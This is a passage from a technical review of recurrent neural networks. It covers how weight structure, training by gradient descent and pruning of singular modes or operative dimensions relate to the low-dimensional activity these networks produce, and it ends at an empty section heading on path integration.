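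The size of the exceptions depends on the angle between m and n. For a network of 100 units with m and n at right angles, the formula that Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues derived gives a PR of 95 when k = 2 and 2.2 when k = 20. At k = 20, the mode greatly amplifies noise along n and passes it to m, so the variance along m is much larger than in any other direction. If k stays at 20 but n = −m, the PR rises to 99, because activity along m now suppresses itself and the variance in this direction is a twenty-first of the value in the others. The two networks with k = 20 have weight matrices with the same singular values, 20 and 99 zeros, and receive the same noise, but one produces about two dimensions of activity and the other almost a hundred.

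Wan and Rosenbaum call the second effect low-rank suppression. In their main example, the weights consist of a mode of strength 10 with n = −m and a random part with g = 0.5. When they applied a constant input along m, the response was more than 11 times smaller than the response to an input in a random direction. At steady state, the response y along m to an input of size 1 satisfies y = −10y + 1, so y = 1/11. When they gave each unit its own slowly varying noise, the variance along m was 132 times smaller than along a random direction. Apart from this one component, the variances of the activity fell off about as slowly as those of the noise. In a feedforward network with the same matrix, the signal passes through the weights only once, so the strong mode instead amplifies its own direction and the output is close to one-dimensional.

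A linear network can't have a strong mode with n = m, because activity along m would grow without limit. Wan and Rosenbaum show that activity is suppressed if the strong output patterns together span the same subspace as the strong input patterns, even if each output pattern doesn't match its own input pattern. For example, two modes suppress activity if they turn it from one pattern to another and back with its sign reversed. Activity is low-dimensional when at least one strong output pattern is at right angles to all the strong input patterns.

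Theorists often draw the entries of m and n independently with mean zero, so the two vectors are nearly at right angles in a large network. Wan and Rosenbaum argue that this choice is not typical of nature. If a network's weights have a nonzero mean, their average forms a strong mode whose input and output patterns are both uniform across the units, and therefore aligned. The same holds for a model of cortex with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In that model, suppression means that the recurrent input nearly cancels the external input, and neuroscientists observe this balance of excitation and inhibition in cortical circuits.

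The analysis assumes that the network stays close to a stable resting state and that its input has many dimensions. A network performing a laboratory task often receives only a few input signals and weak noise, which is closer to the single-signal case. The result is a stronger warning for brain recordings, where an area may receive thousands of inputs and nobody knows how many vary independently.

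### Networks that generate their own activity

A random nonlinear network with g above 1 needs no input, because it stays chaotically active on its own. In *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, Clark and colleagues calculated that its PR grows in proportion to N. The reason lies in the size of the covariances. Every unit has about the same variance C, and two different units typically have a covariance of about c/√N, where c doesn't depend on N. The denominator of the PR contains N squared variances, which add up to NC², and about N² squared covariances of size c²/N, which add up to Nc². So

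PR = (NC)²/(NC² + Nc²) = N × C²/(C² + c²).

The PR is proportional to the number of units, but the fraction C²/(C² + c²) is small even for very strong weights. Close to the onset of chaos it is tiny, roughly (g − 1)³/4.27. In a network of 100,000 units with g = 1.1, about 1,600 independent patterns would grow from the silent state. The formula gives a PR of only about 23, so a few of these patterns account for most of the variance.

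The proportionality to N also doesn't show whether a network is chaotic. Clark reports that theorists have since matched the covariance matrix of this chaotic network to that of a linear network with the same weights and a noise input. The linear network is stable, meaning that small disturbances in it die away. The two networks have identical principal-component variances, so PCA doesn't show whether a network generates its activity or merely filters noise. These results assume Gaussian weights. Xie and colleagues found that when a few connections are far stronger than the rest, even the connection strength at which activity starts depends on the size of the network.

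Connections in real brains aren't independent of one another. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark and colleagues built weight matrices from random modes whose strengths they could choose, with the number of modes proportional to N. They found that the PR of the activity depends on only two properties of the weights, their variance and their effective rank, and that raising either one raises the PR. The effective rank is the participation ratio of the squared mode strengths, divided by N. The time course of a single unit's fluctuations depends only on the variance, so recording one unit at a time would not reveal the effective rank.

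Near the onset of chaos, an effective rank of e reduces the PR to a fraction e/(1 + e) of its value for independent weights with the same variance. As a rough illustration, the fruit fly's wiring has a PR_W of 0.18 times the number of neurons, which in this model corresponds to an effective rank of about 0.28. The PR of the activity would then be 22% of its value for independent weights. The illustration is rough because the model draws the input and output patterns of each mode independently, while Clark and colleagues found that in the fly they overlap in a structured way. When the theory includes such overlaps, two numbers are no longer enough to determine the PR.

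At a fixed effective rank, the dimension of these networks' activity grows with network size, unlike in a low-rank network with a fixed R. If the network grows from 100 to 100,000 units, the dimension grows a thousandfold when the effective rank stays at 0.28, whereas x stays in the same few dimensions when R stays at 2. A description with a few latent variables therefore works for the low-rank network but is unlikely to work for these networks.

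### Replacing the weight matrix

The theory so far derives activity from weights. If we start from the activity instead, low-dimensional activity is always consistent with low-rank weights, even when the actual weights are not low-rank.

Suppose that every post-activation vector r that a network visits lies in a d-dimensional subspace. Let U be an N × d matrix whose columns have length one, are at right angles to one another, and span this subspace. Multiplying a vector by UUᵀ projects it onto the subspace and leaves it unchanged if it is already there. For every visited r, therefore,

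W U Uᵀ r = W r.

If we replace W by WUUᵀ and run the network from the same initial state, with the same inputs and no noise, it follows the original trajectory exactly and produces the same output. At the first step, r is the same as before and lies in the subspace, so the recurrent drive is the same and x moves to the same next state. The next r is therefore also the same and lies in the subspace, so the argument repeats at every later step. The new weight matrix has rank at most d.

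For the two-unit networks on the diagonal, U has the single column (0.71, 0.71), and every entry of UUᵀ is 0.5. Multiplying either the cross-wired or the self-exciting matrix by UUᵀ gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which is the uniform network. All three networks have the same low-rank replacement, so their activity on the diagonal is identical.

Replacing W with WUUᵀ + A(I − UUᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and A is any N × N matrix, also gives the same trajectory, because the second term contributes nothing at visited states. Each unit's incoming weights form a row of N numbers, and the trajectory fixes only the d coordinates of this row that lie within the subspace. For N = 100 and d = 10, this means activity constrains 10 numbers per unit, or 1,000 of the 10,000 weight parameters. The other 9,000 remain free even if an experimenter records every unit perfectly and knows every input.

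The 1,000 constraints apply to combinations of weights. In the two-unit example, the weights in each row must add up to 2, but the difference between them is free, so neither weight is known. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, counted constraints similarly for networks that settle into a steady response to each of P stimuli. Each unit supplies P equations for its N incoming weights. In their networks, a unit is silent whenever its summed input is negative. A silent response constrains the weights less than an active one because it shows only that the input was not positive.

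The constraints sometimes determine the sign of a single weight. In the simplest example, a unit receives two inputs with weights w₁ and w₂. Its activity is 1 when both inputs are 1, and it is silent when the first is 1 and the second is −1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0. The first weight could be positive, negative or zero, but the second must be at least 0.5.

### Where the replacement fails

The identity requires all of r to lie in the subspace, and a typical dimension count doesn't establish that. A count based on x isn't enough, because r can have more dimensions than x. PCA also subtracts the mean activity, so the subspace must include the direction of the mean as well as the components. Most importantly, ten components that hold 95% of the variance leave 5% of it outside the subspace.

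In the random linear network, a task can depend on the remainder even when the remainder holds little variance. At g = 0.5, the patterns b, Wb and W²b hold 98% of the variance. Suppose U contains only these three. The replacement matrix still turns b into Wb, Wb into W²b and W²b into W³b, but it maps W³b almost to zero. The state then contains the last four inputs and nearly nothing of the earlier ones. This loses only about 0.4% of the variance. But in the original network, the input from five steps ago lies along W⁴b, which has 0.3% of the variance, and readout weights along that pattern could recover it. A task that requires this input would depend completely on that component, so the replacement network would fail at it.

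The strongest weights may act on a component with little variance. The earlier rank-one network with n = −m and a strength of 20 suppresses activity along m. Of its 100 components, the one along m has the least variance, about 0.05% of the total. Dropping this component and keeping the other 99 makes WUUᵀ zero, so the replacement network has no recurrent connections. With the same noise, its variance along m is 21 times as high as in the original network.

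Nonlinear networks can also magnify the error. Dropping a small component changes r slightly, which changes the next state and so the next r. Near a stable resting state, such errors stay small. Near the border between two attractors, a small error can send the state to the wrong one, and in a chaotic network the error grows exponentially. The share of variance discarded therefore doesn't limit how far the trajectories with and without the component can diverge.

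Even an exact replacement matches the original network only for the states used to construct U. The matrix WUUᵀ gives no recurrent response to activity outside the subspace, so a disturbance in r there decays only through the leak, whereas the original weights might damp it, amplify it or turn it into a different pattern of activity. The self-exciting network and its replacement behave differently once the state is pushed off the diagonal. A new stimulus can also push a network off its usual subspace, and independent noise does so continually.

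Trained networks seem to use this difference. Hawes and Nolan found that a low-rank core of the recurrent weights generated the dominant activity in their networks, but the networks also needed higher-rank modes to localise accurately and to cope with inputs that had new statistics. These modes carried correction signals distributed across the network.

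## Why training leaves activity low-dimensional

If activity is low-dimensional, the low-rank matrix WUUᵀ can reproduce it, but training from random weights rarely ends at such a matrix. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, which measures how far the output is from its target. A step can change W only along directions that the activity occupies, so training leaves most of a random starting matrix unchanged.

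### What a gradient step can change

In one step, the recurrent weights change by

−η Σ a(t) r(t)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all times and trials, η is the learning rate and r(t) is the vector of post-activations. The error signal a(t) has one entry per unit, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that unit's pre-activation at time t were slightly higher. The weight from unit j to unit i therefore changes in proportion to the error signal at i times the activity of j, added up over the trials.

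Each term of the sum is a rank-one matrix. If the activity stays within ten dimensions, every row of the step is a combination of ten patterns, so the step has rank at most ten even if the sum has thousands of terms. The error signals also limit the rank. They start in the directions of the readout weights and travel backwards in time through the transpose of W. If the network has few outputs and the signals fade quickly, they occupy few directions, just as the activity does when a network has few inputs and a short memory.

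Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, proved a graded version of these limits. The k-th singular value of the gradient is at most the largest singular value of the error signals times the k-th singular value of the activity. It is also at most the largest singular value of the activity times the k-th singular value of the error signals. In their simulations of networks with two inputs and two outputs, the singular values of both the activity and the error signals fell off roughly exponentially, even when the network was chaotic. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) describes a similar effect in feedforward networks, where each update of the first-layer weights falls mostly within a low-dimensional subspace.

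Many low-rank steps can add up to a high-rank change if the activity moves into new directions during learning. For linear networks, Pellegrino and colleagues proved that the trained matrix has rank at most 2R + m + d, where R is the rank of the initial weights, m the number of inputs and d the number of outputs. If the initial weights are zero and there is one input and one output, the rank is at most 2. If the initial weights have full rank, the bound exceeds the size of the matrix and so places no limit on the rank. The change is then approximately low-rank only because its singular values fall rapidly. Pellegrino and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network to push a simulated hand towards targets, then trained it further with a sideways force on the hand. The first phase changed the weights by a matrix of approximately rank three, and the second added two rank-one components in different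 directions.

The two-unit networks show what training leaves alone. Suppose that three networks start with these weights:

| Initial rows of W | Rows after training | Network |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 1.4), (1.4, −0.4) | (0.1, 1.9), (1.9, 0.1) | Cross-wired |
| (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | Uniform |
| (1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.5) | (2, 0), (0, 2) | Self-exciting |

Each row initially adds up to 1, so activity on the diagonal fades. We train the networks to hold their activity, with the sum of the two units as the output and every trial starting on the diagonal. The activity and the error signals both lie on the diagonal, so each step adds the same amount to all four weights. Once the steps total 0.5, the networks have the final weights in the table. All three networks undergo the same rank-one change and have the same loss at every step, so the differences between them come entirely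 from their initial weights.

The same argument applies to the network of 100 units with activity in ten dimensions. If the activity stays in those ten dimensions throughout training, the 9,000 free weight parameters keep their initial random values. In real training, though, activity shifts as the network learns, and noise pushes it in every direction. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can add components outside the subspace that the activity has visited. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually erase the remaining random values.

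### Low-rank changes in three tasks

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, measured these changes in networks of 256 tanh units. In the flip-flop task, the network receives positive and negative pulses on two channels and must store the sign of the last pulse on each. In the Mante task, it receives two noisy signals and a cue that selects one of them, and must indicate whether the average of the selected signal is positive or negative. In the Romo task, it receives two pulses separated by a delay and, after another delay, must indicate which was larger.

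Schuessler and colleagues drew the initial weights W0 independently at random with variance g²/N. They then trained every recurrent, input and readout weight with Adam, with no constraint on rank. After training, they calculated the change ΔW = W − W0 and replaced it with its R strongest singular modes, keeping W0 intact. They defined the functional rank as the smallest R at which the loss fell below 5% of its initial value.

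With g = 0, the initial weights have no random part, and the loss of the truncated network dropped to about zero at rank 2 for the flip-flop task, 4 for the Mante task and 6 for the Romo task. With random initial weights, the functional rank stayed between 2 and 10 in all three tasks. It rose with g in the flip-flop task and changed less in the other two.

W0 nevertheless dominated the full matrix. Its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is about g√N, or 14.4 for 256 units and g = 0.9. The norm of ΔW did not grow with the number of units, and it shrank as g rose. A trained matrix of this kind is almost the same as the random one it started from, so its singular values decline slowly.

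Random initial weights also made learning faster. The number of epochs (rounds of training) needed to reduce the loss to 5% of its initial value fell steadily as g increased, until the initial activity became chaotic and learning slowed again. Since a smaller ΔW was enough when W0 was stronger, Schuessler and colleagues suspected that W0 amplified its effect. They tested this by shuffling the entries of W0, which preserves their statistics but destroys any match with ΔW. The shuffled networks performed much worse in all three tasks, except when g was very small.

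Given this test, we can conclude from a low functional rank only that few modes had to be added to one particular random matrix, not that those modes could perform the task alone or with another random matrix of the same strength.

Schuessler and colleagues also trained a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Keeping ten modes of the weight change was enough to reach the final accuracy, whereas truncating the full weight matrices required keeping more than half of the 256 modes per layer. Low-rank changes therefore also occur in language tasks, where the input is not restricted to a few channels.

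### Why the change has low rank in a linear network

Schuessler and colleagues explained these results with a linear network that receives a constant input of 1 and must produce an output ẑ at the end of a long trial. In this example, m is the input vector, w is the readout vector, and both are random with length one. Only W changes during training. Apart from a scale factor, the activity settles at (I − W)⁻¹m, and the output is

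z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m.

When g is below 1, the inverse equals I + W + W² + …, so the output adds up the signals that pass through the recurrent weights any number of times. A small change δW alters the output by wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹ δW (I − W)⁻¹m. The factor on the right is the activity that reaches the altered weights, and the factor on the left determines how strongly their effect reaches the output. Gradient descent therefore changes W at the rate

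(ẑ − z) (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ w mᵀ (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹.

In a large network, the initial output is close to zero because m and w are nearly at right angles. Writing B for (I − W0)⁻¹, the initial rate of change is

ẑ Bᵀw mᵀBᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, even though B has full rank, because it is the product of a single column, the error signal Bᵀw, and a single row, mᵀBᵀ, which is the transpose of the settled activity Bm. The random matrix changes both patterns but does not add new ones.

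It also makes both patterns longer. Bm is the sum of m, W0m, W0²m and so on, the same patterns that a single input signal produces in a random network, so its squared length is

β = 1/(1 − g²).

Bᵀw has the same squared length. To first order, the output grows at a rate of ẑβ² and reaches its target after a learning time of 1/β², or (1 − g²)². At g = 0.6, learning takes 41% as long as it does without initial weights, and the final change is 64% as large. At g = 0.9, these figures are 3.6% and 19%. Simulations of 1,024 units followed this dependence on g well, although the learning time at a given target often differed from the first-order prediction.

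The result of shuffling follows from the same calculation. The learned change's effect on the output is proportional to its overlap with the activity times its overlap with the readout pathway, and each overlap contributes a factor of β with the original W0. After shuffling, the new activity shares only the component m with the old activity, and the new pathway shares only w with the old pathway, so both factors fall to 1. The output drops to (1 − g²)² of its target, or 41% at g = 0.6 and 3.6% at g = 0.9.

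Later training steps could raise the rank of ΔW. Without initial weights, the gradient contains only the vectors m and w, so the rank never exceeds two. With initial weights, repeated multiplication by B and Bᵀ produces further vectors. But the first singular value of ΔW initially grows in proportion to learning time and the second in proportion to its cube, so the second is much smaller early in learning. In this task, the first mode solves the problem before the second becomes large.

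This explains a change of rank one, but not the ranks of 2 to 10 in the nonlinear tasks. Schuessler and colleagues note that nonlinear units may add learning directions, and that some tasks may need directions that only W0 can provide.

### Small initial weights and minimum-norm solutions

When a network starts with very small weights, its random initialization contributes almost nothing to the trained weights, so the structure that gradient descent tends to produce is easier to see. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained a linear network to keep a running sum of a noise signal, with older inputs fading at a chosen rate. Early in training, the gradient of the input vector is proportional to the readout vector and vice versa, so both grow towards their average direction. The recurrent weights develop a single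 strong rank-one mode along this direction.

One eigenvalue then separates from the cluster of small random ones. In an example with 250 units and a target decay rate of 0.2 per time constant, this eigenvalue rose to about 0.8, which cancels four-fifths of the leak and makes the memory last five time constants instead of one. Training changed the direction of the activity and how long it lasted, but the activity was roughly one-dimensional both before and after learning.

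If the initial weights are strong enough, the cluster of random eigenvalues already contains the target value. The network can then learn in what Bordelon and colleagues call the lazy regime, where the input-output mapping changes quickly while the internal recurrent dynamics stay nearly fixed. The final weights then remain close to the initial weights, so their high dimension comes mostly from the initial weights.

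Starting from small weights also leads towards a minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that solves the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a linear network that must reproduce the size of a brief input pulse after a delay. Many weight matrices can do this, but gradient descent from small weights aligns the input vector, the readout vector and a single recurrent mode.

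Their equations also give the strength of this mode. For a delay of one time constant, its eigenvalue ends at about 0.69. For a delay of two, it reaches 1, and the activity persists. For longer delays, the weights would still align, but the eigenvalue would exceed 1 and the activity would grow without limit, so Qian and Pehlevan capped it at 1. With this cap, training ends at the minimum-norm solution.

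The function a network computes does not determine how it learns, even if its weights always have rank one. Four overlaps determine the output of a linear rank-one network, and *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* identifies six more quantities that affect learning but not the output. Four of these are the squared lengths of the input weights, the readout weights and the two recurrent patterns. The other two are the overlap of the input weights with the recurrent output pattern and the overlap of the readout weights with the recurrent input pattern.

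For example, suppose all four vectors have length 1 and the two extra overlaps are zero. Doubling the input weights and the recurrent output pattern, while halving the readout weights and the recurrent input pattern, preserves the four overlaps that determine the output. But how fast each overlap changes depends on the sum of two squared lengths. Rescaling raises this sum from 1 + 1 = 2 to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so the network starts learning about 2.1 times as fast.

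The difference can also change the course of learning. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* compares two networks whose activity and output matched, even when the input was noisy. When both were trained on the same new task, only one network's loss plateaued for a while. An experimenter could therefore use learning as a perturbation to distinguish circuits that otherwise behave alike.

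Past training does not always leave a trace in the hidden quantities. When a linear network learned one task, then a second, then the first again, plain gradient descent returned all ten quantities to their earlier values. A combination of the weights stays constant during this kind of learning, which ties the hidden quantities to the visible ones. Adding noise to the targets broke this constraint, and the hidden quantities drifted while the function stayed almost the same. So the final weights can depend on the starting point and the training procedure as well as the task.

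### Starting from high-dimensional activity

In most of these examples, activity is low-dimensional before training begins. Strong initial weights are a harder test because they can make the initial activity chaotic and high-dimensional. *KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) trained 500 networks of 256 units with g between 0 and 3. Each network received a point on a circle as input and had to output its position after a delay without input.

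They followed each gradient step from the output error to the resulting change in activity. One operator, P, describes how a small change at one moment spreads to later moments. Its reversed version, P*, carries the output errors back in time and gives the error signals a(t). A second operator, K, turns these signals into a weight change and gives the effect of that change on the network's update at every moment. P then carries these effects forward in time. The full change in activity is −P K P* Err, where Err is the output error.

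For a standard recurrent network, the correction that K produces at time t is

Σ [u(t)·u(t′) + r(t)·r(t′)] a(t′),

where the sum runs over all other times and trials as well as t itself. Each moment therefore receives a blend of error signals, weighted by how similar its input and activity are to those at other moments. If two moments have the same input and activity, they receive the same correction even if their errors call for opposite ones. Low-dimensional activity leaves few independent ways to vary the correction over time.

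Hazelden and colleagues found that P had a high effective rank throughout, but K had only about 7 effective dimensions even at g = 3. Before training, 95% of the variance in the activity of a network with g = 2.33 spanned about 40 PCs. Training brought the activity onto a low-dimensional ring of stable states. Networks with large g learned faster than those with small g, and their activity kept more dimensions after training.

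The figures of 7 and 40 are hard to compare, so they don't show that K compresses 40 dimensions to 7. For this architecture, the part of K that comes from training W has the same effective rank as the post-activations, so a network with 40 dimensions of activity should have a K of roughly similar rank. The discrepancy probably comes from the counting method, since Hazelden and colleagues averaged K over some of its axes (trials, times or units) before finding its modes. Averaging over trials would remove activity that differs between trials, and a chaotic network has a lot of such activity.

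Hazelden and colleagues conclude that the collapse results from the network's structure, "over and above the nature of the underlying task". This is hard to establish because, by their own theorem, the rank of K cannot exceed the combined dimension of the activity and the input, and the task supplies the input and shapes much of the activity. The architecture does make the same weights act at every moment, which is why the corrections blend, but how severe this bottleneck is depends on the activity and the input.

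The experiments suggest that both architecture and task affect the dimension. With rectified linear units, which do not saturate at high input, K had a higher rank on the same task and the trained dynamics were often more chaotic. In GRUs, another type of gated recurrent network, K also had a much higher rank when g was large. These comparisons hold the task fixed, so they support a role for architecture. In the standard networks, however, K ended training with a similar rank whatever the initial g, which suggests that the task sets much of the final dimension. The sweep over g used only one simple task, so it cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

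A low-rank correction also doesn't explain by itself how 40 dimensions of activity disappear, but it could suppress them by saturating the units. Suppose training drives every pre-activation to about 1.5 or −1.5, where the slope of tanh is only 0.18. The random weights, which have strength 2.33, then act on small fluctuations as if their strength were 2.33 × 0.18, or 0.42. This is well below 1, the strength at which random activity sustains itself, so the fluctuations die away in every direction even though the random weights are still there.

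*Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives a fuller theory of such a transition for networks that learn slowly through feedback. The theory predicts a critical feedback strength and a corresponding time in training at which the dynamics change and the network moves towards a stable state. Simulations agreed with these predictions. The collapse thus depends on the whole network's nonlinear response, which the rank of a single gradient step does not capture.

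The rank of K also doesn't fully explain why large g speeds up learning. In the linear task with constant input, the gradient depends on one settled activity pattern whatever the value of g, but learning is still 28 times faster at g = 0.9 than at zero because of amplification. Chaos further complicates the comparison, because Schuessler and colleagues found that it slowed learning, while Hazelden and colleagues saw learning speed up across their range. Hazelden and colleagues capped the size of the gradients, which may have prevented the very large steps that chaotic networks can produce.

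Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues make a narrower claim in a later paper, *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026). They prove that K depends only on the similarity of the variables that the weights multiply. They call the resulting restriction "self-referential bias" because current activity limits what the next step can change. They also note that P can strongly alter the effective rank of the full correction. They describe the bias as "complementary to, rather than a general explanation of" low-dimensional learned dynamics, which seems the right reading of the evidence.

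### Task, starting point and learning rule

A simple task, low-dimensional initial activity and the bias of gradient descent could each contribute to low-dimensional activity after training. In most trained networks all three occur together, so the best evidence comes from changing one while holding the others fixed.

Qian and Pehlevan used a delayed-recall task to isolate the preference for particular weights. They searched for solutions that minimised a weighted sum of the total squared activity and the total squared weights, rather than relying on ordinary training. When the weight term dominated, the solution had rank one. When the activity term dominated, the network used high-rank weights that passed the stimulus through a chain of patterns and amplified it shortly before the output was due. The task requires remembering a single number in both cases, so its simplicity alone does not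 force the weights to have low rank.

The activity stayed low-dimensional across the whole range, even where the weights had high rank, because amplification along the chain put most of the variance into its last patterns. The PR rose with the rank of the weights only when Qian and Pehlevan also penalised sensitivity to noise. Their search in nonlinear networks again produced high-rank weights when the activity penalty dominated. Given these results, the small-weight bias of gradient descent is a good explanation for low-rank learned weights but a poor general explanation for low-dimensional activity.

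Varying g on a fixed task tests whether trained activity is low-dimensional only because it started that way. In the sweep by Hazelden and colleagues, when g was below about 1.5, activity before training settled to a single stable state and was already low-dimensional, so training had little high-dimensional activity to remove. At g = 2.33, where the initial activity was chaotic, training clearly reduced the dimension. Low-dimensional initial activity is therefore enough to explain low-dimensional trained activity in many networks, but it is not necessary.

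The evidence for the task's role is less direct. The bound on task complexity limits how many dimensions smooth activity can have, and the functional ranks of 2, 4 and 6 at g = 0 show that different tasks require different weight changes. But these ranks don't follow from a count of inputs and outputs. The Romo task has the highest rank of the three, although its stimulus is only two pulses and its answer is a single choice. Schuessler and colleagues therefore call for a definition of task dimension based on the computation itself. A stronger test would add variables to one task in steps, repeat training at several values of g, and measure the activity and ΔW.

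Even without such a test, the untrained network is a useful control. Running it with the same inputs, noise and trial lengths shows how much of the low dimensionality existed before training. A fall from 40 PCs to a few has to be explained by learning, but the size of ΔW alone can't explain it, because a small change to the weights can move the whole network from chaos to a stable state.

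## Removing parts of the weight matrix

A trained weight matrix often stays close to its random starting values, and low-dimensional activity constrains only a small share of the weights. The rest may be unnecessary for the task. Researchers can test this by removing part of the matrix and measuring how much worse the network performs. The result depends heavily on how they choose what to remove and whether they also test the network on unfamiliar inputs.

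### Keeping the strongest singular modes

Krause and colleagues trained 20 networks of 100 units on each of two tasks. They did not constrain the weights, and they started each network from different random weights. In the first task, context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy signals and must judge the one that a cue selects. This is a version of the Mante task. In the second, sine-wave generation, the network receives one constant input and must output a sine wave whose frequency depends on the input's level.

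Krause and colleagues then kept the k strongest singular modes of W and deleted the others. In one example network per task, recovering the original performance took 88 modes for integration and 86 for sine waves. They counted performance as recovered once the mean squared error of the output was no more than four times that of the intact network. This criterion is lenient because it lets the typical error double.

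Adding modes didn't steadily lower the cost. One integration network performed well with 60 modes in the two conditions they examined, but with 61 it ended every trial at choice 2, even when choice 1 was correct. They traced the failure to a small change in the recurrent dynamics near the states that the network passes through early in a trial, which sent the state towards the wrong endpoint, and it didn't recover. The final cost is therefore a poor measure of how much a mode contributes, because a small change in the dynamics where paths to the two choices separate can make the whole trial fail.

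A mode's strength also doesn't reliably indicate whether removing it will change the network's activity. Suppose we raise the strength of the cross-wired network's second mode, which acts on the difference between the units, from 1.8 to 3. This makes it the stronger of the two modes and gives W the rows (−0.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −0.5). On the diagonal, the network behaves as before and settles at (1.9, 1.9). If we keep only the weaker mode, the trajectory on the diagonal doesn't change, but if we keep only the stronger one, activity there receives no recurrent drive and dies away.

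### Operative dimensions

To avoid both problems, Krause and colleagues ranked directions by their effect on the network's next step, at states that the network visits. Let a be a direction of length one in state space. Removing it from the outputs of W gives

Ŵ = W − a aᵀW,

a matrix that can't drive the network along a. They start both networks at the same state x, with no noise, run each for one time step and measure the distance between the two results:

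Δf = ‖x(t+1) − x̂(t+1)‖.

At each sampled state, they look for the direction a that makes Δf as large as possible, which they call a local operative dimension. The leak and the input are the same in both networks and cancel, so

Δf = (dt/τ) |aᵀW r|,

where dt/τ is 0.1. This is largest when a points along W r, the recurrent drive itself. Removing any direction at right angles to W r has no effect on the next step, so each state has only one local operative dimension of this kind.

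The last step combines the sampled states. Krause and colleagues multiply each local dimension by its Δf, place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and take the singular value decomposition of L. Its output patterns q₁, q₂, … are the global operative dimensions, in order of importance. The reduced weight matrix is

(q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ + … + q_k q_kᵀ) W.

Each column of L is 0.1 times the recurrent drive W r at one state, so the procedure amounts to a PCA of the drive without subtracting the mean. In the modified cross-wired network, W r lies on the diagonal at every visited state, so the network has one operative dimension. The reduced matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), the same as the uniform network's weight matrix.

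These are column dimensions, which restrict the output side of W. Row dimensions restrict the input side, so that the recurrent weights no longer respond to activity along a. The altered matrix is W − W a aᵀ, and

Δf = (dt/τ) |aᵀr| ‖W a‖.

A row dimension therefore matters only if the activity has a component along it and the weights respond to that component. Several row dimensions can matter at a single state, and Krause and colleagues find them by numerical search. Keeping k of them gives a matrix of the same form as the low-rank replacement WUUᵀ.

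For integration, they sampled 120 states, 15 along the average trajectory of each of eight conditions. For sine waves, they sampled 121. The operative dimensions recovered the original performance with far fewer directions than the singular modes did:

| Task | Units | Singular modes (one network) | Column dimensions (average) | Row dimensions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 100 | 88 | 15 | 27 |
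| Sine-wave generation | 100 | 86 | 29 | 41 |
| Sequential digit recognition | 200 | more than 175 | 58 | not given |

In the digit task, the network receives a handwritten digit one pixel at a time. The intact network's accuracy was 94%, and the criterion for this task was 95% of that, or about 89%.

The reduced networks reproduced both the outputs and the full trajectories of the originals. The operative dimensions were almost unrelated to the strongest singular modes, with only the first few weakly aligned. The choice of sampled states mattered, since operative dimensions computed at random points in state space gave much worse performance for the same rank.

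### Why the number is small

Krause and colleagues conclude that much of the trained connectivity is functionally irrelevant. Something close to this had to be true for the states they sampled. Every column dimension is a combination of the vectors W r, so there can't be more column dimensions than the number of dimensions the activity r spans. This limit holds for any weight matrix, trained or not, and they also found low-dimensional operative subspaces at earlier stages of training. The low count follows from the low-dimensional activity and doesn't show that training organised the weights.

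The bound doesn't determine how many dimensions a task needs. Fewer than ten PCs account for 95% of the variance of x, well below the averages of 15 and 29. The networks therefore seem to depend on low-variance components or on dimensions that the tanh function adds.

Krause and colleagues varied the complexity of the task by training networks to generate between one and five sine waves at once, each controlled by its own input. The dimension of the activity and the number of operative dimensions rose with the number of waves. They found the same pattern in integration networks that had a single output and chose among up to nine signals, even though the singular values of W looked much the same throughout.

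Krause and colleagues also linked operative dimensions to particular functions by sampling only some of the trials. In the integration networks, the dimensions from one context were only weakly aligned with those from the other, and a matrix built from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other. The dimensions for the two choices overlapped more, and a matrix built from trials that ended in one choice did comparatively well on trials that ended in the other. This fits an earlier description of such networks, in which the state moves along a different line attractor in each context and the two choices lie at opposite ends of the line. They did not see this division in the raw weights or individual units.

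This is a step towards a mechanistic explanation because it connects a function to a part of the weight matrix that an experimenter can keep or remove. But column dimensions are the directions of the recurrent drive, so the separation between contexts mainly shows that this drive points in different directions in each. It doesn't show that separate connections perform the computation in each context, since every unit can contribute to both subspaces.

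The results are compatible with the finding by Schuessler and colleagues that shuffling the initial weights W0 ruins a trained network. The reduced matrix gives almost the same drive W r as the original at every sampled state, and this drive includes the contribution of W0. Shuffling replaces W0 r with a different random vector of about the same length. The network therefore depends on W0 only through its effect on the few patterns of activity that the network visits.

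Krause and colleagues tested the reduced networks with new noise but the same input conditions as in training. They note that their method guarantees a match only at the sampled states. Near states where the network's activity changes slowly, a few operative dimensions preserved the slowest direction, along which the network stores its decision, but restoring the fast-decaying directions required the full matrix. The fast-decaying directions govern how the network recovers after being pushed off its usual path. Much of the matrix might therefore be unnecessary in familiar conditions but still matter when conditions change.

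### Path integration with fewer modes

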